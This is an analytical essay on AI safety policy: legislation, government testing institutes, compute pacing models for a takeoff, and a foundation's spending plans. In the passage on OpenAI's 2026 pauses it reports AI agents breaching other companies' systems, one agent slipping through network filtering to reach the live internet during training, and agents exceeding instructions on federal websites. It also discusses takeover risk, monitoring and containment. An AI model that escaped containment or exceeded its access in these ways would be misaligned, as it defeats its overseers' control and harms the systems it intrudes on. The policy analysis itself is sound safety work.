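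A federal law that overrides state laws is riskier, because w could be negative. If it replaced strong rules in California with weak national ones, safety groups would be worse off than with no federal law. Trahan's revised bill avoids much of this problem by setting a national minimum that states can exceed.

Waiting for the election seems to have improved the safety groups' position. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would rush through their own bill in the final weeks of the old Congress. After the vote, Irwin and colleagues thought that even bans on superintelligence might get serious consideration. Refusing a weak bill for three weeks carried fairly little risk, because the election date was fixed and the polls favoured the Democrats.

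Holding out for another two years would be much riskier. President Trump can still veto any federal bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even on Hashim's highest count, Democrats would be 11 senators and 29 representatives short. They will need Republican votes or a bill that Trump is willing to sign, so a lasting party split over AI would hurt safety groups.

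Many forecasters expect the most dangerous AI systems to arrive before the next president takes office in January 2029. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. If she is right, safety groups have good reason to accept modest federal minimum standards in 2027 and keep pressing the states for more, but much less reason to accept a law that stops the states from acting.

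## Public bodies built before the critical period

A law on dangerous AI is of little use unless the government employs people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Britain, the United States and the European Union had all started building such teams by early 2024. Their experience is a good test of the claim that nobody can build an institution quickly once the critical period has begun. It also shows what can happen to an institution between its founding and the critical period.

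### How long they took to build

In April 2023 British ministers announced an AI taskforce with £100 million in funding. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, wrote that when he arrived in June the department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Within a year there were about 30 technical researchers. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when leading labs agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park to let governments test models before release. In June 2024 Anthropic said it had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, though some testing of unreleased models had probably started a few months earlier. By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026).

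The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit, with initial funding of about $10 million. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards.

The EU acted more slowly but gave its AI Office much stronger powers. The office enforces the AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Makers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

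| Start | Milestone | Months |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce announced, 24 April 2023 | Anthropic confirms a pre-release test, 20 June 2024 | 14 |
| US institute announced, 1 November 2023 | Access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 29 August 2024 | 10 |
| EU AI Act proposed, 21 April 2021 | Commission sets up the AI Office, 24 January 2024 | 33 |
| EU AI Act proposed, 21 April 2021 | Power to fine makers of general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | 63 |

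A country that started in December 2026 and followed Britain's schedule would confirm its first pre-release test in February 2028. If it followed the EU's schedule, it could first fine a lab in March 2032. Both dates would be too late if the AI Futures Project is right that the critical period falls in 2027.

Under longer forecasts, the testing team still loses much less value than the law. With Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, spread evenly, a testing team that needs 14 months has a 95 percent chance of being ready in time, and a law that needs 63 months has a 79 percent chance. If the five-year chance of transformative AI is 60 percent, those figures fall to 81 and 38 percent. The law would then have to be about twice as useful as the testing team to be worth the same effort.

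Money could have shortened some of these delays, but not all. Britain normally requires ten years' residence for its highest level of security clearance, so a foreign expert can't get it quickly at any salary. Parts of the work also have to happen in order, a constraint Ord calls serial depth. A lab won't hand over an unreleased model until the testers have somewhere secure to keep it, and testers learn what to look for partly by testing earlier models.

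The United States provides some evidence that governments can move faster when they are worried. According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), President Trump ordered his team in June 2026 to design voluntary tests for the most advanced models, and the details were final by 3 August, about two months later. But the government already had a testing body that had worked under agreements with the labs for almost two years, and the tests covered only hacking.

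Britain's early start was most useful in November 2026, when the institute briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Burnham had the institute publish the briefing letter, and the Prime Minister's Office promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) to release details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. A government without such a team would have had to rely mainly on the labs for that judgment. Outside evaluators with established reputations benefited similarly when they obtained deep access to a leading lab in 2026.

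### Access that depends on permission

In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that the British institute was one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. This included Anthropic's Mythos, according to Westminster Brief, but four months later the institute couldn't get the next version.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

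Politico reported the request on 24 September, and the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed it (Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain's AI minister had lobbied behind the scenes. The earlier work helped, since a brand-new agency would probably have found it harder to get access restored. But the interruption lasted at least 17 days, which in a fast takeoff is long enough for a lab to train and start using an important model.

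The labs had been an obstacle in the institute's first year. In a May 2024 report covered by Computer Weekly, MPs worried that some developers weren't giving the institute the access they had promised at Bletchley. In its reply, the government agreed to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

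The institute still has no legal right to see a model. In November 2026, 30 months after the MPs' complaint, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of such a right among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. It also pointed out that nobody has the power to stop a release, even if the institute's assessment is worse than the company's own. A three-year-old body can therefore lack the powers it would need in a crisis, and its supporters shouldn't assume that it will gain them with time.

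Even a right to access would have limits, because companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. But if the US government told Anthropic to withhold a model, Anthropic would have to defy one of the two governments or stay out of the British market. The EU's powers have the same weakness. In July, another Commons committee concluded from earlier American restrictions that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

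### What happened to the US body

The American institute kept its original name for 19 months, until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI remained the labs' main contact for voluntary testing, but it was now also supposed to help American companies compete and to guard against foreign rules the administration considered burdensome.

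A year later the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). That removed much of its value to anyone outside the government, because a legislator, a foreign agency or a donor deciding when to spend a reserve can't act on test results without seeing them.

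The new testing framework has been just as secret. The White House finalised it in August but still hadn't released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September the administration settled a freedom of information lawsuit by agreeing to produce documents, then withheld the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are good reasons to keep some details of a hacking test secret, but the public can't tell whether the framework covers anything besides hacking, or what happens when a model does badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

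Technical work continued throughout. In July, NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the US body, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI. So the government can still find out whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon. But in 2025 and 2026 it lost a body whose main purpose was safety and that would tell the public about such risks.

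### A new name and the same staff

Britain also renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The minister responsible told MPs in a letter (Kyle (2025)) that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But the AI Now Institute warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory was turning the government's attention towards military and national security uses of AI.

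The new name seems to have mattered less than they feared. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had included both safety and security in the institute's scope from the start. The institute's 2026 warning was about systems that might escape human control, a subject the new name seemed to play down. In October the Treasury gave the institute another £120 million, more than the taskforce had started with (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)).

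Politics probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. Britain changed its governing party in 2024 and its prime minister again by 2026, but none of the governments wanted to abandon the institute. The US body lost its original purpose within five months of a change of president. Two cases can't show how often this happens. But if a body had a 15 percent chance each year of losing its useful functions, it would have a 61 percent chance of keeping them for three years and a 20 percent chance for ten. Someone who founds an agency in 2026 for a danger they expect in 2036 should plan on having to rescue or rebuild it.

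Dependence on the labs is harder to see than a change of name. The British institute relies on companies for access and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it also tests. The same Treasury package includes £100 million for a separate AI biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This doesn't prove that anyone has softened a finding, but an official who wants to criticise a lab knows that the lab can withdraw its cooperation, and the public can't easily tell when an official has held back a criticism.

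Public bodies also compete with private ones for staff. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, gave evidence to MPs in October as chief scientist of Resolution, the new nonprofit with the $160 million grant (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026)). He still works on AI safety, but a donor who funds a well-paid nonprofit may be taking people from the only organisation that can brief a prime minister with official authority.

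### Tests for the wrong danger

Checking models at release fits the critical period less well, because the greatest danger may come when a lab uses a model for its own research, months before selling it or without selling it at all. The summit at Bletchley treated release as the moment when governments needed to check a model, which made sense when the main worry was that a member of the public might use a chatbot to build a weapon. The EU's rules also apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on training and on internal use before release as another of its ten gaps.

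The American tests concentrate on hacking, which is understandable because the White House finalised them days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A government that waits for incidents will usually know more about the danger it is testing for, but it will also tend to choose a danger that has just been in the news.

Early rules can have the opposite problem. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later. The slow process helped here because, as with the FRONTIER Act, legislators could still add the missing rules to the draft.

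An institute can also make a government feel that it has already dealt with a problem. When peers and MPs asked about regulation, ministers described the institute's research and testing. Those answers were accurate, but testing 30 models doesn't give anyone the power to stop another one. The institute may have delayed a law in this way, although no one can know whether Parliament would have passed one without it. Its work has also strengthened the case for legislation. Both parliamentary reports on AI this autumn called for new law, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) recommended a single regulator with the means to enforce its decisions.

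### Staff, access and incident reports

Technical staff have been the most durable part of these bodies. People who can design a good test for biological risks can learn to test for hacking or sabotage, and they stayed useful in both countries after the bodies' names and priorities changed. They can also advise government decision-makers more directly when it matters. In September Burnham's government made the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, security adviser to its AI Taskforce as well (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

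Staff at a public body can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without a lab's permission. The AI Security Institute tested two and found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A tester shut out by every lab could therefore learn roughly what the best released models could do half a year before. That delay is tolerable if the danger is spread over decades, but if the danger peaks early, the delay could be longer than the whole critical period.

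Access agreements have been much less reliable, because they depend on particular companies and on the US government. Over decades, new labs would overtake the current ones, and the testers would have to negotiate again each time. A legal duty on whoever builds the most capable models would last longer, so the EU's approach suits anyone who expects a long spread and can accept a five-year wait.

Governments had barely started incident reporting, so it can hardly be said to have stayed useful. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a committee chair had to ask ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what reporting requirements existed. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Governments can announce such a duty quickly, but the records take years to build up. An office with ten years of reports could tell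 whether serious failures were becoming more common, but one that opens during a crisis has no earlier reports for comparison.

A long spread also makes institutional decay easier to tolerate. With the same 15 percent yearly risk, a body would keep its useful functions for six or seven years on average. If the government took 14 months to rebuild it each time, the body would be working about 85 percent of the time. With a single peak, the body has to be working in those particular months, and a government that discovers in the first week that it needs to rebuild will probably not finish in time.

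## Dividing a lab's computing power during the takeoff period

A government institute can test a lab's models, but the lab decides how much of its computing power goes to making them safe. A takeoff is the months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything. During that period, a lab would have to keep deciding how much computing power to spend on safety as its own models sped up the research.

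### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power, or compute, it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. It made the pledge well before it expected to build the systems that worried safety researchers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, mentions the pledge as a forerunner of this year's proposals.

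The OpenAI team meant to use the compute lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI then broke it up. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and never come close to giving it 20 percent.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the pledged compute would have become a small part of its total. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. By mid-2027, when the four years end, that fifth would equal 1.25 percent of OpenAI's compute if the total doubled every year, and less than 0.1 percent if it quadrupled every year. A lab that wants to reserve compute for a later emergency has to promise a share of whatever it owns when the emergency comes, and outsiders need some way to check that it keeps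 the promise.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers the American government four ways to slow the labs down. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which labs use all their compute to serve customers. The second would require labs to use minimum shares of their compute for outside customers and safety research, for example 70 percent and 25 percent, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The third would bar labs from using a model for AI research until it was about nine months old. The fourth is a cap on risk, with independent assessors judging whether each company stays below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

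Compute floors need a way to tell safety research from capability research, and a lab could easily label one as the other. The AI Futures Project would therefore make labs publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute, so that any capability research done there would also help their competitors. It would start with a floor of about 5 percent and raise it if the work produced real progress on safety.

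The 1 percent cap comes from an invented example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In this example, good regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent risk spread over 18 months and three leading companies is about 1 percent per company per month.

In August the group was confident that labs should slow down sharply once AI could fully automate software engineering, but its members disagreed about whether labs should start immediately. Slowing down early would mostly lengthen the wait before takeoff rather than the takeoff. It might also use up some of the American lead, which the group estimated at four to eight months, or about a year if American labs stopped and Chinese labs had less to copy. But a government that plans to act at a later milestone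 might change its mind or notice the milestone too late, and early rules would give regulators practice.

By November the group's forecasts had become much shorter, and it wanted to start almost at once. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15 percent cap on compute for capability research from January 2027, which they estimate would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In August the group had called the risk cap its best guess at the ideal rule. On the same blog, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments. He also compares waiting for a model to become dangerous before stopping to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.

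Amodei has also changed his mind about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of that year's models was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each lab, then coordination among labs in democratic countries, and finally an effort to include authoritarian governments.

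Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause but called for a legal speed limit, under which a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, which Lifland expects to delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company keeps it up throughout takeoff. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

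### Two kinds of hazard

More time makes a takeoff safer only if the lab uses it to learn something useful. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate how much a lab would have to learn, using an example from the AI Futures Project. In his model, a lab moving at full speed gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

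Gan applies the distinction between state risk and transition risk to each month of the takeoff. State hazard is the danger of running a model of a given capability for another month. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. If a lab takes twice as long to make the same progress, it faces more months of state hazard but the same total step hazard. During a pause, step hazard stops, but state hazard continues because the lab still has its current model.

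Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the present model and of every later one. If safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. Under that assumption, compute floors that stretch the takeoff in Gan's scenario from 18 months to 30 would raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points.

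### Learning first and repeating the path later

Growing compute makes a delay cheaper than it seems. Write K for the compute a full-speed lab has at some stage of its takeoff. It uses 0.5 × K for capability research. A lab that starts a year later has 4 × K at the same stage, because compute quadruples in a year. To do the same research it needs a share x such that

x × 4K = 0.5 × K

so x is 0.125. With one eighth of its compute instead of one half, the late lab can reach every milestone exactly a year after the full-speed lab. It can use the other seven eighths for safety research or customers.

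In the most cautious version of Gan's plan, a lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year and makes no progress on capabilities. It then follows the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of its compute and keeps the rest in safety research. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent figure is based on safety research being 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario. At the main scenario's productivity, the risk is 2 percent.

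The table compares versions of the plan. The fourth column gives the minimum productivity of safety research, relative to the main scenario, that each version needs to stay under Gan's monthly risk cap.

| Plan | Months of learning first | Risk in the main scenario | Productivity needed | Services lost over five years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 75% | fails the cap | 0% | 0% |
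| All spare compute to safety | 12 | 2% | 0.69 | 13% | 100% |
| Usual 5 percent for safety after the first year | 12 | 9% | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% |
| Cheapest version that meets the cap | 7.5 | 8% | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% |

The cautious plan's five-year loss is only 13 percent, but customers would get nothing for 30 months. The loss is small because most of the value comes late, when the lab has far more compute and much better models. At full speed, services over five years are worth 13.65 times as much as services over the first two years.

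A lab without customers would also struggle to pay for the extra chips the plan needs. Gan assumes compute keeps growing whatever the lab does. If it only doubled during the year of learning, repeating the path would take 25 percent of the lab's compute. If it didn't grow at all, repeating the path would take the original 50 percent, and the delay would free no compute. So the cautious plan probably needs investors or a government willing to fund a lab through two and a half years without sales.

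### How productive safety research has to be

Gan caps the total hazard at 4.9 percent a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the cap, so the lab has to halve it about 5.8 times. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months in the main scenario, for a total of 17.2 months. Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months, about as long as a rival would need to catch up, so the whole takeoff can last no more than 30 months. If safety research is less than 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, times as productive as he assumes, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, it is unknown whether any plan can meet both.

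A lab could meet the cap every month and still take a large total risk. A hazard that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's plans have a much lower total risk because their hazard is far below the cap for most of that time.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's example to find how productive the research must be for a one-year pause to reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. A month of research at the usual share of compute would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Both risk figures are judgments, and treating the 40 percent as the result of a one-year pause is Gan's own assumption. He notes that other people put the danger much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, and surveys of AI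 researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent.

Better measurements could save a lot of money and lives. A regulator who can rule out only productivities below 0.69 must accept the 13 percent loss of services to be sure of keeping both promises. If evidence ruled out any productivity below the main scenario's value, the loss would drop to 4.1 percent. Testing how well today's safety methods carry over to stronger models is therefore a good use of compute before takeoff, when a failed experiment causes little delay.

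### Why early knowledge protects more

Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the hazard of every month that follows, while knowledge gained in the last month protects almost nothing. Gan values an extra month of learning at

value = m × A − w

where A is all the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model for that month. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, since 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75. At the start of takeoff, a month of research at the usual safety share is therefore worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117.

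The value turns negative at about month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little hazard is left to prevent. In the scenario, capabilities improve slowly for a year and then very fast, so three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, and a lab that waits until the danger is obvious has almost no time left to learn.

The case for learning early partly depends on how Gan models research. In his equations, safety learning depends on the share of compute a lab devotes to it, not the amount. A lab that devotes all its chips to safety for a month at the start learns as much as one that does so a year later with four times as many chips. If the number of chips also matters, early research achieves less than in the model. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If it continues, as in the risk profile with late entrenched power, knowledge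 gained near the end of the takeoff is still useful afterward.

### When waiting pays

Waiting can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge would be out of date by the time it was needed. Gan tests this with a one-year pause in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety research, then repeats the rest of the path. The table shows the remaining chance of catastrophe.

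| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the lab pauses at the start | Risk if it pauses in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where it lowers the risk by about three percentage points. That is a small benefit, given that a lab might misjudge how far the takeoff has gone. Here, fading knowledge would represent Ord's nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what will help against a distant threat.

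The best time to pause also depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose that early knowledge doesn't fade and that safety research has become three times as productive by month 15. A rough calculation with Gan's equations gives a risk of about 15 percent if the lab takes a one-year pause at the start, and 36 percent if it waits until month 15. For a one-month pause, waiting is slightly better, with a risk of about 68 percent at the start and 63 percent in month 15. This is because a year of early learning already removes almost nine tenths of the later hazard, which leaves little for better research to add, while one early month removes only about a sixth.

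A lab that can pause only briefly may therefore have good reason to save its pause for later. But it would need to recognise month 15 when it came. A lab running at full speed would also have exceeded Gan's cap in month 13, and pausing later can't undo the risk it has already taken.

### Taking compute from customers

A lab can also build safety knowledge without delaying its models by serving fewer customers. In Gan's second paper, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months of average service. If the lab uses more of the extra safety compute early in the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from a full-speed risk of 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also slows capability research.

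Customers also lose less when a lab shifts compute to safety research early, because the lab has less compute and weaker models then, so the services they give up are less valuable than later ones. Front-loading doesn't usually have this advantage. A donor who spends early, for example, loses the investment returns.

However, customers aren't always the best source of compute for safety work. Once the takeoff is over, the lab no longer needs compute for capability research. If it can give that compute to customers straight away, they lose a lot with every month of delay, so it is better to take safety compute from customers and finish the takeoff on time. If customers would end up with less than 63.5 percent of the compute, it is better to slow capability research instead.

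The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute. At one leading lab, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending, according to its 2026 accounts. Based on those figures, Gan finds that capability research should give up the compute, even if customers could use all of it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Two pauses at OpenAI show how a lab has reacted to danger. The first came after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. In August the company disclosed that, for two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it spent the time securing its research environments and extending its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed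 on hold.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports how much compute this takes. OpenAI pledged the same percentage in 2023, but for alignment research. Monitoring makes current models less dangerous to run, while the promised research would also have protected people from later ones.

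The new tools didn't prevent the next incident. On 20 September, an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. This supports Westover's doubts about safety cases, since OpenAI's failed because of a fairly ordinary flaw in network security.

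OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. The wider halt was probably shorter, because OpenAI decided on it hours after a disclosure on 25 September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

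The changes were substantial for such a short delay. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Each model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

In Gan's scenario, an 11-day pause at the start of takeoff would reduce the risk only from 75 to about 73 percent, even if the lab moved all its capability compute to safety research. His model treats safety knowledge as building up smoothly, so it can't measure the value of fixing a particular vulnerability before a more dangerous model finds it. The effect of a pause also depends on which work the lab stops. Lifland estimates that delaying a model's initial training by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous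 capabilities by only two or three days. OpenAI's September pause was broader than a delay to initial training, and the company expects to have to pause again.

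## Testing a mixed plan against four risk profiles

A foundation has to choose a spending plan before it knows which risk profile it faces, because it can't react to an incident within hours, as OpenAI could by stopping a training run. Suppose the foundation can spend the whole fund within two years, hold everything for a critical period, or split the money between building institutions early, funding steady research and keeping a reserve.

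The table scores each plan from 0 to 10 under the four profiles. The last profile is late lock-in, in which a small group makes its power permanent after people have solved the technical problem. The scores are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

| Plan | Early peak | Late peak | Long spread | Late lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend within two years | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Hold for a critical period | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
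| Split | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Fast spending does best under an early peak because the money arrives in time, but it scores only 6 because the field can't use that much money well at once. Holding scores 8 under a late peak because by then the fund has grown and there may be good AI labour to buy. It does badly under a long spread, where no year is clearly the best time to spend. Splitting is the best plan only under a long spread, but it never scores below 4.

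### Expected value and regret

To get a plan's expected value, the foundation multiplies each score by the probability of that profile and adds up the results. If it puts 40 percent on an early peak, 20 on a late peak, 25 on a long spread and 15 on late lock-in, splitting is worth

0.40 × 5 + 0.20 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 = 5.05

Holding is worth 4.45 and fast spending 4.3.

A foundation that doesn't trust its probabilities can use regret instead. Manski (2023) defines regret in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* as the gap between what an action achieves and what the best available action would have achieved in the same circumstances. Under a late peak, for example, fast spending scores 3 and holding scores 8, so fast spending has a regret of 5. Under the minimax regret rule, the foundation chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

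| Plan | Early peak | Late peak | Long spread | Late lock-in | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend within two years | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Hold for a critical period | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Split | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Splitting wins by both rules here, but a confident forecast can change the first result. With 80 percent on an early peak, 10 percent on a late peak and 5 percent on each of the other two profiles, fast spending scores 5.4 and splitting scores 5.05. If the other three profiles keep their original proportions, fast spending overtakes splitting once an early peak is more than about 66 percent likely. The regrets don't change, because the regret rule ignores probabilities. This makes the rule useful when the probabilities are guesses, but it wastes good evidence when there is any.

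Minimax regret is also flawed because adding an irrelevant option can change the choice. Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, according to a lecture from Cemmap, a London econometrics centre. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan that scores 10 under a late peak and 0 under everything else. Its largest regret is 6, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best score under a late peak from 8 to 10, so the largest regret from splitting rises to 4, while the largest from holding stays at 3. If the foundation followed the rule, it would now switch from splitting its money to holding it.

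The scores matter more than the choice of rule. If splitting scored one point less under every profile, its expected value would fall to 4.05, the lowest of the three, and holding would rank first under both rules. The original scores also assume that a mixture does better than the average of its parts. If half the fund went to each of the other two plans and the benefits added up, the expected value would be 4.375. Splitting scores 0.675 higher than that because the first dollars in each use are assumed to do the most good, and because institutions and steady research suit spending spread over a long period. A donor who doubts this should give splitting lower scores.

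Climate researchers can get their scores from models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from the published literature, used them to derive candidate policies, and ranked the policies by largest regret. The robust choice was to cut emissions faster, so a robust plan isn't always a compromise between extremes. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends a similar approach to AI, testing strategies against hundreds of plausible futures instead of arguing about one forecast, but for now those tests would rest mostly on judgment.

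### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

A foundation may want to give an early peak more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the field is least prepared for it. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes this argument with a simple model. With logarithmic returns, extra work is worth more on a problem that will get less work in total. If AI comes soon, others will have little time to contribute.

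He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that, using estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, extra work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable.

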